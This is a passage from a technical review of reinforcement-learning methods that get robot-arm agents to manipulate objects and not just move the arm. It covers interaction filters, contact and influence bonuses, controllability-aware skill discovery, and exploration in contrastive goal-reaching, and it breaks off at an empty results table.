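A single false arrow can make it look as if a path exists when it doesn't, and the risk grows with the number of objects. For tasks with obstacles, Chuck and colleagues therefore used a simpler rule that checks only whether the part the agent controls interacted directly with the target object. This rule rejects some real successes, such as when the agent pushes the block with another object.

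### Detection errors and learning speed

The test detected interactions well. Chuck and colleagues measured its error rate on data in which half the examples were interactions, so guessing would be wrong half the time. The comparison methods used other signals, such as a model's gradients or attention weights.

| Task | Null-counterfactual test | Best comparison method |
|---|---|---|
| Two colliding shapes | 4.5% | 13.7% |
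| Six colliding shapes | 7.4% | 16.0% |
| Air hockey | 11.3% | 14.3% |
| Robot arm pushing a block | 5.1% | 6.2% |
| Robot arm in a kitchen | 7.2% | 19.7% |

These rates are less reassuring than they look, because interactions are far rarer in real training data than in the data used to measure them. If the test wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary time steps, and real interactions made up 0.5% of all steps, false alarms would outnumber real interactions by about ten to one. Chuck and colleagues don't separate false alarms from missed interactions, but their filter can require a minimum number of interactions per trajectory, which offers some protection.

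The errors seem to have barely hurt performance. Agents whose filter used the learned test did as well as those whose filter used the simulator's true contacts, and sometimes better. Chuck and colleagues suggest that the learned test may reject contacts that barely move the object.

They then trained agents in the simulated kitchen, where the arm opens a microwave, and on three versions each of a task with colliding shapes, a robot pushing task and air hockey. They ran five trials per method. The baselines included training without relabelling, ordinary relabelling, relabelling that replays surprising transitions more often, and ELDEN, a method that rewards the agent for exploring interactions. HInt learned at least as fast as every baseline, and up to four times as fast, measured in steps of experience. In a plot of 3,000 goals from the colliding-shapes task, the filter removed the trivial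 goals at the object's starting position and left goals that more closely resembled the real ones, which supports the proposed explanation.

The set-up limits what one can conclude. The main experiments took relabelled goals from the end of the episode, although Andrychowicz and colleagues had found that random later states worked better. In a smaller comparison, with three trials per version, the filter seemed to help with either choice. Air hockey also needed a distance reward, because no agent learned the task with a sparse one.

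HInt with learned interactions needs less experience than ordinary relabelling, but it took between 1.4 and 2.7 times as long to run for the same number of steps. Much of its advantage could disappear when a simulator can generate experience quickly, but on a real robot, experience is usually scarcer than computation.

The method also needs a state that is already divided into objects. In a small test with images, Chuck and colleagues took each object's outline from the simulator, and the error rate was still 13.9%. They expect little benefit in tasks where interactions matter less, such as some kinds of walking. They add that in driving or drone flight, the agent may need to avoid interactions.

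### Rewarding contact or influence

HInt is a filter and can't create contact, so it has nothing left to relabel if the arm never touches the block. Several researchers have therefore rewarded the agent for interacting with the object.

The simplest signal is touch. Vulin and colleagues put force sensors on the end-effector of a simulated arm and used the reward

r = 0.75 · 1[the object is at its goal] + 0.25 · 1[total force so far exceeds a threshold]

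The threshold was 10 newtons for pushing and for picking and placing, and 3 newtons for sliding a puck, which needs only a short strike. Once the total passes the threshold, the bonus continues until the episode ends, so the agent gains nothing by pressing harder. The method also made time steps after the threshold ten times as likely to supply relabelled goals.

In five runs per task, agents with both changes learned all three tasks within about 800 to 1,200 episodes. Agents with ordinary relabelling learned more slowly even on the standard tasks, and struggled with pushing and pick-and-place when Vulin and colleagues made the targets harder. Harder targets don't make the block harder to hit, so early misses can't fully explain this difficulty. Adding the force readings to the agent's observations, without the bonus or the new sampling, made no consistent difference. The sensors' placement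 was crucial, because an agent could otherwise earn the bonus by pushing on the table.

Seitzer and colleagues measure influence instead of touch. Their causal action influence is the mutual information between the action A and the block's next state B′, given the current state s:

C(s) = I(B′; A | S = s)

C(s) measures how much knowing the action helps to predict what happens to the block. If the block is out of reach, no action affects it and C(s) is zero. If the gripper is beside the block, C(s) is positive even when the arm moves away, because C(s) depends on the state and another action would have moved the block. Seitzer and colleagues estimate C(s) by comparing a learned model's predictions for 64 random actions.

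With this measure as the only reward, an agent learned within 2,000 episodes to grasp an object, lift it and hold it in the air. Over ten runs, agents that received the measure as a bonus added to the task reward reached a 60% success rate at pick-and-place four times as fast as agents using hindsight relabelling alone. If the bonus was too large, it outweighed the task reward.

Seitzer and colleagues also used the measure to replay episodes with more influence more often, leaving the reward unchanged. They select whole episodes because the agent needs the steps before contact to learn how to reach the object. This sped up learning on the rotating table as well, where an object's movement alone is little evidence of what the arm did. Like HInt, the measure requires an accurate model and a state already divided into objects, and they found that neural networks can struggle to learn how actions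 affect objects.

A third kind of bonus depends on how the gripper and the object move together. In *Mutual Information-based State-Control for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2020) reward the mutual information between the gripper's state and the object's state within a trajectory. This reward is high when the object moves a lot and the gripper's position predicts where the object is, and zero when the object's state never changes. Without any task reward, their agents learned to reach for objects, push them, slide them and pick them up. Adding this reward to the task reward and another goal-reaching objective raised success at picking and placing from 4.3% to 48.9%.

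These measures and the null-counterfactual test give different answers in simple situations:

| Situation | Touch | Causal action influence | Gripper–object information | Null counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper beside the block, moving away | no | yes | no | no |
| Gripper holding the block still in the air | yes | yes | almost none | yes |
| Gripper pressing on the table, far from the block | yes, with badly placed sensors | no | no | no |

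The null counterfactual is the most suitable test for deciding which trajectories to relabel, because it depends on what actually happened to the block. Causal action influence is better suited to exploration, since it rewards the arm for reaching positions from which it could move the block. When Chuck and colleagues used it as an exploration bonus, it performed about as well as ELDEN on the tasks they tested.

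A bonus also risks rewarding the agent for something other than the task. Filtering, as in HInt, avoids this risk because it changes which data the agent learns from and leaves the task reward alone. Under Vulin and colleagues' reward, an arm that touches the block early and then does nothing useful still collects up to a quarter of the maximum. That is a sensible trade-off for getting an untrained arm to the block.

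## Skill discovery that varies the arm and leaves the object alone

A bonus for touching or influencing the block requires someone to decide beforehand that the block matters, but unsupervised skill discovery does not. The agent first learns a set of distinct behaviours, called skills, without being given a task, and later combines them to reach whatever goals it receives. If none of its skills moves the block, no combination of them can bring the block to b*. Agents trained with early methods often learned many ways to move the arm but none to move the object.

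A skill is a policy π(a | s, z) with z fixed to a particular value, which can be a label or a short vector. At the start of each training episode the agent draws z at random and keeps it until the end, and the reward encourages it to behave differently for different values of z. After this training, a second policy, the high-level controller, learns to reach goals by choosing a new z every few steps. So z conditions the policy much as the goal g does, except that nobody decides in advance what each z means.

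### Mutual information and arm poses

Most early methods maximise the mutual information between the states S that the agent visits and its skills Z:

I(S; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | S)

*An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2022) defines entropy, H, as the average information needed to determine the value of a random variable. H(Z) is the uncertainty about which skill the agent is using before observing the state, and H(Z | S) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. H(Z) is constant because the agent always draws z from the same distribution. The agent can therefore change only H(Z | S), which it reduces by visiting states that reveal which skill it is using.

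DIAYN ("Diversity is all you need") does this with a second network called a discriminator. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the discriminator q(z | s) learns to predict the skill z from the state s, and the agent's reward increases with the probability that q assigns to the correct skill.

Suppose an arm has four equally likely skills, so H(Z) is 2 bits. Each skill takes the gripper to a different corner of the table and leaves the block alone. The final state identifies the skill with certainty, so H(Z | S) is zero and the mutual information is 2 bits, the maximum. If the arm instead pushed the block to four different corners, the mutual information would still be 2 bits. The block's position adds no information once the arm's pose has identified the skill. If anything, the step-by-step reward favours arm poses, because the arm can reach a recognisable pose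 within a few steps, while the block's position reveals nothing about the skill until the arm has touched it.

The four gripper positions can be close together. Mutual information stays the same under any invertible transformation of the states, including shrinking them, so positions a millimetre apart score as highly as corners if the discriminator can distinguish them.

DADS, another early method, writes the same mutual information the other way, as H(S) − H(S | Z). It learns a model that predicts the next state from the current state and the skill, and rewards skills whose effects are predictable but differ from one another. The mutual information still can't exceed H(Z), and four arm poses already reach that limit, so the H(S) term gives the agent no further reason to cover more of the table.

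*Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2022) reports the same problem without any object in the scene. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, agents trained with DIAYN and DADS learned to hold different poses in place instead of walking. The usual fix was to show the discriminator only the robot's x and y coordinates, which gets the robot walking but gives it no incentive to learn anything except moving around.

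### Travelling far with the arm alone

Their own method, LSD, rewards distance travelled. A learned function φ maps each state to a vector with as many dimensions as z, and the agent maximises

J = E[(φ(s_T) − φ(s₀))ᵀ z], subject to ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖ for all states x and y

The product is large when φ moves far in the direction of z. The constraint prevents φ from changing by more than the state changed, so the agent can only earn a large reward by finishing far from where it started, in a different direction for each z. On Ant, LSD produced skills that travelled far in almost every direction, without anyone singling out the x and y coordinates.

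When the state includes an arm and a block, though, ‖x − y‖ is the same full-state distance that makes parking attractive in goal-reaching, and the arm can make it large without moving the block. *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Park, Lee et al., 2023) argues that neither LSD nor the mutual-information methods give the agent any incentive to learn harder skills such as moving an object.

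DIAYN's mutual information objective does not favour moving the block, but LSD's objective does slightly. If the gripper moves 30 cm and the block stays put, the state changes by 30 cm. If the block moves with the gripper, the state changes by √(30² + 30²), or about 42 cm. But the state usually also includes joint angles and other arm variables. If these contribute another 100 units, moving the block increases the total change only from about 104 to 109. The agent also has to discover this small gain before it can pursue it, and while the block never moves, the data cannot train φ to respond to it. An LSD agent may therefore get stuck varying the dimensions that are easy to change.

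In LSD, this neglect also affects goal-reaching. After training, the agent can reach a goal state g without a high-level controller by choosing the z that points from φ(s) to φ(g). If φ responds only to the gripper, two goals with the same p* but different block positions give the same z. Once the gripper reaches p*, φ(s) equals φ(g), so the agent has no direction to follow, wherever the block is.

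### A distance that depends on control

Park, Lee and colleagues' remedy, controllability-aware skill discovery (CSD), keeps LSD's objective but replaces ‖x − y‖ with a distance that the agent learns as it trains. A model predicts the next state as a normal distribution with mean μ(s) and covariance Σ(s), using transitions from the agent's current skills. The distance is

d(s, s′) = (s′ − μ(s))ᵀ Σ(s)⁻¹ (s′ − μ(s))

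The distance d equals −log q(s′ | s), up to scaling and an added constant, where q is the model's probability for the transition, so less likely transitions are longer. In the experiments Σ(s) was diagonal, so d is the sum of each dimension's squared prediction error divided by its variance.

Suppose the gripper's position typically varies by 2 cm around the prediction at each step, while the block, which the arm seldom touches, varies by 0.1 cm. A 2 cm deviation in the gripper's position then adds (2/2)² = 1 to the distance, and a 2 cm deviation in the block's position adds (2/0.1)² = 400. Once the agent has learned to push the block and its position typically varies by 1 cm, the same deviation adds only (2/1)² = 4. As the agent masters a dimension, the distance gives it less weight, so the reward shifts toward dimensions that are still hard to control.

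Unlike a plain novelty bonus, CSD also requires the agent to move in the direction of z. The model may assign low probability to random flickering in the background, but the flickering is as likely to point against z as along it, so on average it adds no reward.

The learned d need not behave like an ordinary distance, but Park and colleagues prove that the constraint on φ has the same effect as if d were the length of the shortest path between two states, with each step counted in its easier direction. A transition therefore counts as easy if the agent could replace it with a series of easy steps. This is useful when it steers the agent to changes that no easy detour can produce, but less so when actions are hard to undo. If the gripper can easily push a block to the right but can rarely pull it back, the pull gets the same value as the push.

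### The Fetch and kitchen experiments

The main test used three tasks from Fetch, a set of simulated robot-arm environments: pushing an object, sliding it across a slippery table, and picking it up and placing it. Each method had eight runs per task. Agents trained on the full state for 80,000 episodes of 50 steps, without being told which part of the state described the object. Only CSD learned to move the object in diverse directions in all three tasks. Agents trained with LSD, DIAYN and DADS mostly varied the arm's joint angles.

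As a result, a high-level controller that had to bring the object to a goal did much better with CSD's skills than with the others. An agent that learned the goal-reaching tasks from scratch solved sliding after much longer training, but still failed at pushing and at picking and placing.

In a simulated kitchen with 13 tasks, such as opening a microwave or lifting a kettle, each agent learned 16 skills. Park and colleagues then ran 50 episodes with randomly drawn skills and counted a task as discovered if at least one episode completed it, which is a lenient criterion. CSD discovered about 10 of the 13 tasks on average, compared with 4 for DIAYN, 2 for LSD and 0 for DADS. DIAYN's agents therefore did not ignore objects completely, at least where a bump might be enough to move one.

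The kitchen runs also offer some evidence that CSD works for the reason given. After about 4,000 episodes, the learned distance was large for moving the sliding cabinet door. This distance fell once the agent could move the door, and the agent went on to lift the kettle and open the microwave.

### Showing the discriminator only the object

Earlier researchers avoided the problem by giving the discriminator, or the corresponding part of other methods, only the object's x, y and z coordinates. Park and colleagues call this restriction the oracle prior. The policy can still use the gripper's position to choose actions, but varying that position no longer earns reward. This prior plays the same role in skill discovery as the goal map m(s) = b does in goal-reaching.

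LSD's original results on the Fetch tasks relied on this prior. Park and colleagues found that, with the prior, LSD moved the object in more directions than rival methods, even when those methods also received Zhao and colleagues' bonus for the information shared between gripper and object. When LSD trained on the full state, it ignored the object, so its behaviour depended heavily on the choice of coordinates. In most cases, CSD without the prior did about as well as the best earlier method with it.

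Even with the prior, LSD learned to pick up the object in only three of eight runs in the pick-and-place environment, while CSD, also with the prior, learned to do so in all eight. In the other runs, LSD's agents mostly threw the object away. Throwing is an easy way to make an object travel far, so a diversity objective can favour the dimensions of the object that are easy to change, just as it favours the arm over the object.

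Rescaling is a less demanding alternative because it needs no list of relevant coordinates. Park and colleagues tried two versions with LSD, dividing each dimension either by its standard deviation under random actions or by a running estimate of how much it changed from step to step. Neither led the agent to manipulate objects. LSD also failed when it used CSD's optimisation procedure without the learned distance, so the procedure doesn't explain CSD's success.

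The failure of the running estimate is surprising, because it should also magnify the movements of a block that rarely moves. But it gives each dimension one scale for all states, while CSD's prediction depends on where the gripper and block are. CSD also squares the deviations, which gives rare large movements more weight. The ablation doesn't separate these two differences, so it shows that ordinary normalisation is insufficient but not which part of CSD's distance compensates for this.

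### Explorers that collect goals

Some agents, such as LEXA, explore to find varied states and then train a goal-conditioned policy to return to them. If the explorer seldom moves the block, the policy will get little practice at goals that involve moving it.

In the appendix to the CSD paper, Park and colleagues compared CSD with the kind of exploration that LEXA uses, though not with LEXA itself. In this kind of exploration, five models each predict the next state, and the agent is rewarded for the disagreement between their predictions, summed over all state dimensions. CSD mostly covered more object positions in the manipulation environments and more locations in the walking ones. The gap was clearest for the walking robots, which moved chaotically under disagreement-based exploration but travelled steadily in one direction under CSD.

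This is weak evidence that LEXA fixates on the arm. Once the models can predict the arm's movements, their predictions should agree and the reward for moving the arm should fade. Contact with an object is harder to predict, so it should be rewarded for longer. This gives LEXA's explorer an incentive, which DIAYN lacks, to move on from the arm's easy movements. Park and colleagues also didn't train a goal-conditioned policy on the explored states. They treated the explorer's coverage as a rough upper limit on what such a policy could reach, so the comparison can't show which part of a goal the policy would have pursued.

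### Rare changes are not always useful

CSD steers the agent towards changes that are hard to produce, which are not always the changes a task needs. In a kitchen, the agent could keep working on a stiff drawer when the task involves a cup it already moves easily. *COLLIE* (2026) notes that many skills found without supervision may be irrelevant or even harmful to later tasks, so some researchers now guide the search with human preferences.

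CSD may also miss slow skills, as its designers acknowledge, because it still rewards large changes of state. For example, an agent could learn to knock a jar over rather than ease its lid off. The designers also did not test CSD on camera images, where the agent would first need a description of the scene that separates the arm from the objects.

Other distance measures also favour some state dimensions over others. *METRA* (2023) replaces Euclidean distance with temporal distance, which counts the steps between states and so doesn't depend on the state's units. It discovered varied walking skills for simulated robots directly from images. But when *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) tested it on a broad set of humanoid tasks, it did poorly. That paper suggests that METRA's earlier success may reflect a bias towards moving across the floor, since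 x and y position are probably what a humanoid can vary the most.

Unlike these distances, a distance based on language can reflect which changes matter to the task. *Language Guided Skill Discovery* (Rho, Li and colleagues, 2024) treats two states as far apart if a language model describes them differently. On a task with a robot arm, the prompt asked the model to describe only the distance between arm and object until the object moved, and after that only how far the object had travelled. Waving the arm about then left the description unchanged, so it earned no reward. With another prompt, the agent learned to manipulate only the edible items among four objects. The method needs hand-written rules to turn each state into text, and a person still decides what matters by writing the prompt, though a prompt is easier to change than a reward function.

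### Skills for separate objects and for contact

Several later methods divide the state into factors, usually one per object, so that the agent can't earn all of the reward by moving the arm. *Disentangled Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced DUSDi, which splits z into components and trains each to affect a different factor. In *Divide, Discover, Deploy* (2025), Cathomen, Mittal and colleagues let the user define the factors and choose a suitable discovery algorithm for each.

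Hosseini and Soleymani Baghshah (2026), in *SUSD*, combine this idea with CSD's. They point out that CSD gives a whole transition one distance, which doesn't record whether the arm or the block did something unusual. SUSD instead gives each factor i its own skill vector zᵢ, its own function φᵢ and its own rarity weight:

r = Σᵢ √(−log q(s′ᵢ | s)) · (φᵢ(s′ᵢ) − φᵢ(sᵢ))ᵀ zᵢ

If the agent can already control the arm but not the pot, the weight on the arm is small and the weight on the pot is large. Controlling the arm well is not enough to satisfy the part of the skill that refers to the pot.

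They tested this in a harder kitchen, where the agent had to put food in a pot or move the pot to a particular place. After training, the agents ran randomly chosen skills for 10,000 steps and received a reward of 1 for each step in which a task's condition held. The table gives averages over eight repetitions.

| Task | SUSD | DUSDi | CSD, METRA and LSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butter in the pot | 39.9 | 0 | 0 |
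| Meatball in the pot | 58.9 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Pot on the stove | 20.5 | 1.3 | 0 |
| Pot on the target | 13.8 | 0 | 0 |

Even SUSD met each condition on fewer than 1% of the steps, and its results varied widely between repetitions. CSD scored zero, so its success in the first kitchen did not extend to tasks in which one object has to end up in or on another. Its agents may still have moved objects, because lifting the butter and dropping it beside the pot would earn nothing.

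*SkiLD* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar limit. In a grid-world task about cleaning a car, agents trained with DIAYN and CSD learned to pick up the rag or the soap, but not to use one object on another. SkiLD therefore defines a skill partly by which objects should influence which. It detects influence much as HInt's filter does, but uses the result as a target for the agent. Its agents learned to soak the rag in the sink and clean the car with it.

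SkiLD did best on nine of ten later tasks and was the only method with any success on the two hardest. But it needs a state divided into objects and a reliable way to detect influence, and it doesn't predict which interactions a future task will require.

An earlier method learns to control the object in stages. *Granger Causal Interaction Skill Chains* (2023) describes an agent for the video game Breakout that first learns to control the paddle, then uses it to look for anything the paddle can affect. The paddle hit the ball so rarely that the agent needed 80,000 more steps to detect the interaction. It then practised hitting the ball in four directions. It soon played well, although at that point it hit the ball in the requested direction only about 30% of the time.

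Researchers have since applied the same distinction to agents that learn goal-reaching directly. *Learning Object Manipulation from Scratch via Contrastive Interaction* (Shen, Chuck and colleagues, 2026) separates the part the agent moves, such as a gripper, from the part the goal concerns, and trains more often on moments when the two are about a preset contact distance apart. The designer still chooses the object and the distance.

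## Contrastive goal-reaching and its tests with an irrelevant dimension

Contrastive reinforcement learning needs no reward function and no hand-picked distance measure. The agent receives a goal state and learns from its own experience which states tend to follow which. The goal is a full state that includes a gripper position, so the agent might fixate on matching that position. In several experiments, agents spent the early part of training just moving the arm, but went on to push and lift objects before they had ever reached the goal.

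### Learning which states follow which

*Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) showed that an agent can learn a goal-conditioned value function by learning to distinguish the states it later reached from randomly chosen ones. The method trains two neural networks. One turns a state and an action into a vector, or embedding, φ(s, a), and the other turns a possible future state into an embedding ψ(s) of the same length.

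To make a training example, the algorithm picks a state and action from a recorded episode, then a later state from the same episode. The number of steps between the two states is random, with near futures more likely than distant ones, and averages 100 at a discount factor of 0.99. The state and action form a positive pair with this later state. To make a negative pair, the algorithm combines the same state and action with a future state from elsewhere in the data.

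The InfoNCE loss turns these pairs into a matching problem. For a batch of N positive pairs, one common form maximises the average of

log [exp(φᵢᵀψᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(φⱼᵀψᵢ)]

where φᵢ is the embedding of the i-th state and action, and ψᵢ is the embedding of the state that followed them. The product φᵀψ is large when the two vectors point in the same direction. The fraction can be read as the probability of picking the right state and action, out of all N in the batch, for a given future state. Training raises this probability by pulling ψᵢ towards φᵢ and pushing it away from the other φⱼ.

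With enough data and a perfect fit, the product has a useful meaning:

φ(s, a)ᵀψ(g) = log p(g | s, a) − c(g)

Here p(g | s, a) is the probability of finding the agent at g after the random look-ahead described above, and c(g) depends only on the goal. Since c(g) is the same for every action, the action with the largest φ(s, a)ᵀψ(g) is the one most likely to lead to the goal. The policy, or actor, therefore learns to maximise this product, usually with a small bonus for randomness.

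The probability p describes the policies that collected the data, which may have been pursuing other goals. If the arm never touched the block in the data, every positive pair has the block at b₀, and the networks can learn from the loss only which gripper positions follow which. Hindsight relabelling with full states, a closely related method, has the same limitation. Eysenbach and colleagues describe their result as roughly showing that relabelling is itself a reinforcement learning algorithm.

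### Practising one hard goal

Most goal-conditioned methods collect data by giving the agent goals of varying difficulty. In *A Single Goal Is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2025) gave the agent the same hard goal in every episode. They changed nothing else, so the policy updates still used various states from the replay buffer as goals. They had expected this to work badly because the networks have no data about the goal until the agent reaches it, so their values for it are meaningless until then. Nothing in the algorithm obviously drives exploration either.

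The experiments used a spiral maze and three tasks with a simulated Sawyer robot arm: moving a block from one bin to another, putting a lid on a box, and inserting a peg into a hole. A random policy solved none of the arm tasks in 600,000 episodes of each. Over five training runs, the single-goal agent first succeeded after an average of 3,197 episodes with the lid, 9,329 with the block and 15,895 with the peg.

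Liu and colleagues saved copies of the agent at regular intervals and watched what each copy did. In all three arm tasks, which used a block, a lid and a peg, the agent first learned to move its end-effector to different places, then to nudge and slide the object, and finally to pick it up and direct it. Some of this behaviour, such as punching the lid so that it flipped over, did not help the agent reach the goal. Liu and colleagues judged the order of the skills from recordings and did not measure a threshold for each one.

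One measurement partly supports it. On the lid task, they changed one coordinate of the starting state by 0.1 and recorded how far φ(s, a) moved. The embedding was more sensitive to the lid's position on the table earlier in training and to its height later, which fits the step from pushing to lifting. They also measured sensitivity to the hand's position, but drew no conclusion about whether it peaked first.

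The final policies did respond to the object. The success rate stayed high when Liu and colleagues shifted the lid or the peg by up to 5 cm along each axis at the start of an episode, and held up fairly well when they did so mid-episode. A policy that had only memorised a path for the gripper would have struggled.

Practising one goal is not enough by itself. Soft actor-critic, given the same single goal, rarely reached it on any task, even with hindsight relabelling or rewards that people had designed for each task. Contrastive agents that practised a human-designed range of easy and hard goals also did worse than the single-goal contrastive agent. The single-goal agent lost its advantage when Liu and colleagues replaced the product φᵀψ with one network that took the state, action and goal together. They had to cut the batch size from 256 to 32 for that test, and did so for both agents.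 Some property of the embeddings seemed to drive exploration, but they could not yet identify it.

### Similarity to the goal as a reward

Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* that the actor in effect collects a reward in each state of ψ(s)ᵀψ(g), the similarity between that state's embedding and the goal's. Training then lowers this reward in places the agent has visited without finding the goal.

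The argument for the reward takes a few lines. It assumes that training has made the embedding of a state and action equal to the average embedding of the states that follow:

φ(s, a) = E[ψ(s_f)]

Multiplying both sides by ψ(g) and writing out the random look-ahead gives

φ(s, a)ᵀψ(g) = (1 − γ) E[Σₜ γᵗ ψ(sₜ)ᵀψ(g)]

The right-hand side is a discounted return with reward ψ(s)ᵀψ(g), up to the constant factor 1 − γ. So an actor that maximises φ(s, a)ᵀψ(g) is drawn to states where ψ(s)ᵀψ(g) is high, whether or not they are near the goal.

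Bastankhah and colleagues justify the assumption in two idealised cases, one where the recorded trajectories share no states and one where the embeddings are spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere. In the second case, φ(s, a) is only proportional to the average, but this doesn't change the best action. Both cases describe fully trained networks, whereas the puzzle is about early training. The theorem is therefore better read as a prediction about behaviour than as a proof of it, and it needs support from the experiments.

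A second theorem explains why the reward falls. At the start of training, the network gives nearly every state a similar embedding, so nearly every state looks like the goal. Suppose the embeddings have length 1, and each visited state's embedding has a component of 0.9 in the goal's direction and the rest in a direction of its own. The product of two different states' embeddings is then 0.9² = 0.81, while the product of matching embeddings is 1. With a batch of 256, the probability of picking the right match is about 0.47%, barely better than guessing. If the shared component shrinks to zero, the product for different states falls to 0 and the probability rises to about 1.05%. Training to reduce the loss therefore tends to shrink the shared component, which doesn't help distinguish visited states.

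The theorem states that the visited states' embeddings end up at right angles to ψ(g), with a similarity of exactly zero. It needs several conditions:

- The goal does not appear in the data, and its embedding ψ(g) stays fixed while the others change.
- All the embeddings start with the same component in the goal's direction, plus independent noise.
- The embeddings have many dimensions, the batch is large and the learning rate is small.
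- After every update, the algorithm rescales each embedding to length 1.

In the proof, the update lengthens the vector in other directions but leaves its component in the goal's direction unchanged. That component shrinks only when the vector is scaled back to length 1. Liu and colleagues did not rescale their embeddings, so the theorem does not strictly cover the experiments in which the arm, push and lift skills appeared.

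The equal starting components are also unrealistic, as Bastankhah and colleagues point out, because an agent keeps adding newly discovered places to its data. They found that similarity to the goal still fell in a maze of four rooms, and they think discovering new rooms helps. A new room's states still look like the goal, so when the loss separates the old rooms from the new one, it pushes the old rooms further from the goal.

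To check that this doesn't depend on neural networks, they built a version that stores a separate 16-number embedding for each state in a table. They ran it on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs. Before the agent first solved the puzzle, the states it visited most had the lowest similarity to the goal, but afterwards they had the highest. This reversal makes sense because once the agent has reached the goal, the goal appears in positive pairs with the states along the way, and the loss pulls their embeddings together.

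When Bastankhah and colleagues stored a separate similarity value for each pair of states instead of using embeddings, the agent needed about 100 times as much experience. So the mechanism seems to require that each state has one short vector, used in every comparison.

### When fixation on the arm passes

This could explain why the agent only moves its arm early in training. At first it can do little else. As the gripper visits different places with the block still at b₀, these states become less similar to the goal. States in which the block has moved are missing from the data, so they stay more similar to it. When the gripper eventually bumps the block, the actor's training therefore favours bumping it again. Once pushing has become familiar without leading to the goal, states with the block in pushed positions also become less similar to the goal, while states with the block in the air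 stay more similar.

A distance reward stays the same however often the agent parks in one place, whereas a similarity reward falls with repetition. In the example of the gripper and block on a line, the parked gripper received a distance reward of −4 at every step.

Bastankhah and colleagues looked for this pattern in a task where an arm moves a block between bins. They mapped the similarity to the goal across horizontal positions at several points in training and drew the end-effector's path on top. The arm moved towards regions of high similarity, those regions then lost similarity, and the arm went elsewhere. The maps fit the explanation, but they are observations without an intervention. They also follow the end-effector rather than the block, so they don't show that similarity shifted from gripper positions to block positions.

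The theorem's conditions also suggest when the fixation would last. For an arm, the most doubtful condition is that ψ(g) stays fixed. Bastankhah and colleagues consider this realistic when the visited states are far from the goal and the network is flexible enough to treat them separately. But a parked arm is in the state (p*, b₀), which differs from the goal (p*, b*) only in the block's position. If the block has hardly ever moved, the network has not been trained to respond to its position, and the two states may have almost the same embedding. An update that changes one embedding then changes the other, so their similarity stays high and the arm keeps returning to p*. LSD, the skill-discovery method, has the same weakness when its learned function responds only to the gripper. Nobody has tested whether this happens in contrastive agents. In Liu and colleagues' arm tasks, every training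 run eventually succeeded, so if the problem occurred there, it was temporary.

Experiments with unreachable goals suggest that using a neural network can change how an agent explores. In the table-based version, where each state has its own embedding, the agent explored the whole maze and wandered at random once every state's similarity to the goal had fallen to zero. When Liu and colleagues gave an impossible goal to an agent with neural networks, it seemed to head for the goal, get stuck and leave a fair number of states unexplored. They don't explain why. Possibly the states nearest the goal shared too much of its embedding to stop attracting the agent. An arm would wander if every state's similarity had fallen to zero, but would stay in one place if the states nearest the goal still attracted it.

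The choice of practice goals also matters. Bastankhah and colleagues ran the table-based agent in a maze with two small patches whose embeddings started at right angles to the goal's. The single-goal agent avoided the patches at first, and similarity to the goal fell everywhere else. An agent that drew a new random goal for each episode visited the patches too. Its data then included states with low similarity, so the embeddings of the other states no longer had to move away from the goal's to be distinguishable from those of the patches. The other states' similarity never fell to zero, and the agent often got trapped in small areas where it was slightly higher than elsewhere. For a robot arm, such an area could be a set of gripper positions.

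It is less clear how far the mechanism extends to tasks with many stages. *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration* (Park, Son and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether contrastive exploration and larger networks are enough for much longer tasks. Its agent learned from scratch to build towers of up to eight cubes, but it used the embeddings to find intermediate waypoints and pursued those instead of pursuing the finished tower directly.

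### Planting a false goal

Bastankhah and colleagues provide the best evidence that agents follow similarity rather than the goal itself. In experiments in the four-room maze with ordinary neural networks, they interfered with the agent or its embeddings.

They first moved the agent's starting position closer to the goal at several points in training. The agent went to the nearest region with high similarity, even when a shorter path led to the goal. An agent that knew where the goal was would have gone straight there.

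Next, they chose a patch of floor in the top-right room and fixed its embedding to equal ψ(g). Nothing else about the patch was special. The agent visited that room far more often than in an unaltered run. Even in episodes where it reached the true goal, it often detoured through the patch.

Bastankhah and colleagues also gave every state in one room the opposite embedding, −ψ(g). The agent avoided that room during and after training, and found other routes to the goal. They see this as a possible way to keep agents out of dangerous areas.

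The agent in these experiments was competent, since it could navigate and often reached the goal. The patch attracted it because the patch's embedding matched the goal's. A wrong state, such as a gripper at p* with the block untouched, would probably attract the agent in the same way if ordinary training gave that state an embedding close to ψ(g). But the experimenters set these embeddings by hand, so the results don't show how often training produces such states. The experiments also don't involve goal misgeneralisation, which would require a policy that did well in training and then changed its target when conditions shifted.

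The detours would not have lowered the success rate, because an episode in these experiments counts as a success if the agent reaches the true goal at any point. The agent can visit the false goal before or after the true one and still succeed. Liu and colleagues used the same kind of criterion.

### Two mazes with an extra dimension

If similarity drives exploration, the agent might waste time on parts of the state that are irrelevant to its task. Bastankhah and colleagues tested this by adding a third coordinate, z, to a continuous version of the four-room maze. The agent starts in the top-left corner and the goal is in the bottom-right.

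The single-goal agent was compared with one that combines PPO, a standard algorithm for training policies, with random network distillation (RND), which gives the agent a bonus for novelty. RND trains one neural network to copy another's outputs on the states the agent visits. The copying error is larger in less familiar states, so it indicates how new a state is. The agent's total reward was the novelty bonus plus twice the reward for reaching the goal.

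In one maze, z took a new random value between 0 and 11 at every step while the agent was in the bottom-left room, and stayed at zero everywhere else. Researchers call this a noisy TV, after the idea that a curious agent might watch a flickering screen for ever because the picture is always new. In the other maze, the agent could move along z with no walls in the way, but both the start and the goal were at z = 0.

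To measure exploration, Bastankhah and colleagues divided each maze into cells and calculated the share the agent had visited after 300,000 steps, averaged over at least five runs.

| Maze | Cells | Coverage, single-goal agent | Coverage, PPO with RND | Success, single-goal agent | Success, PPO with RND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
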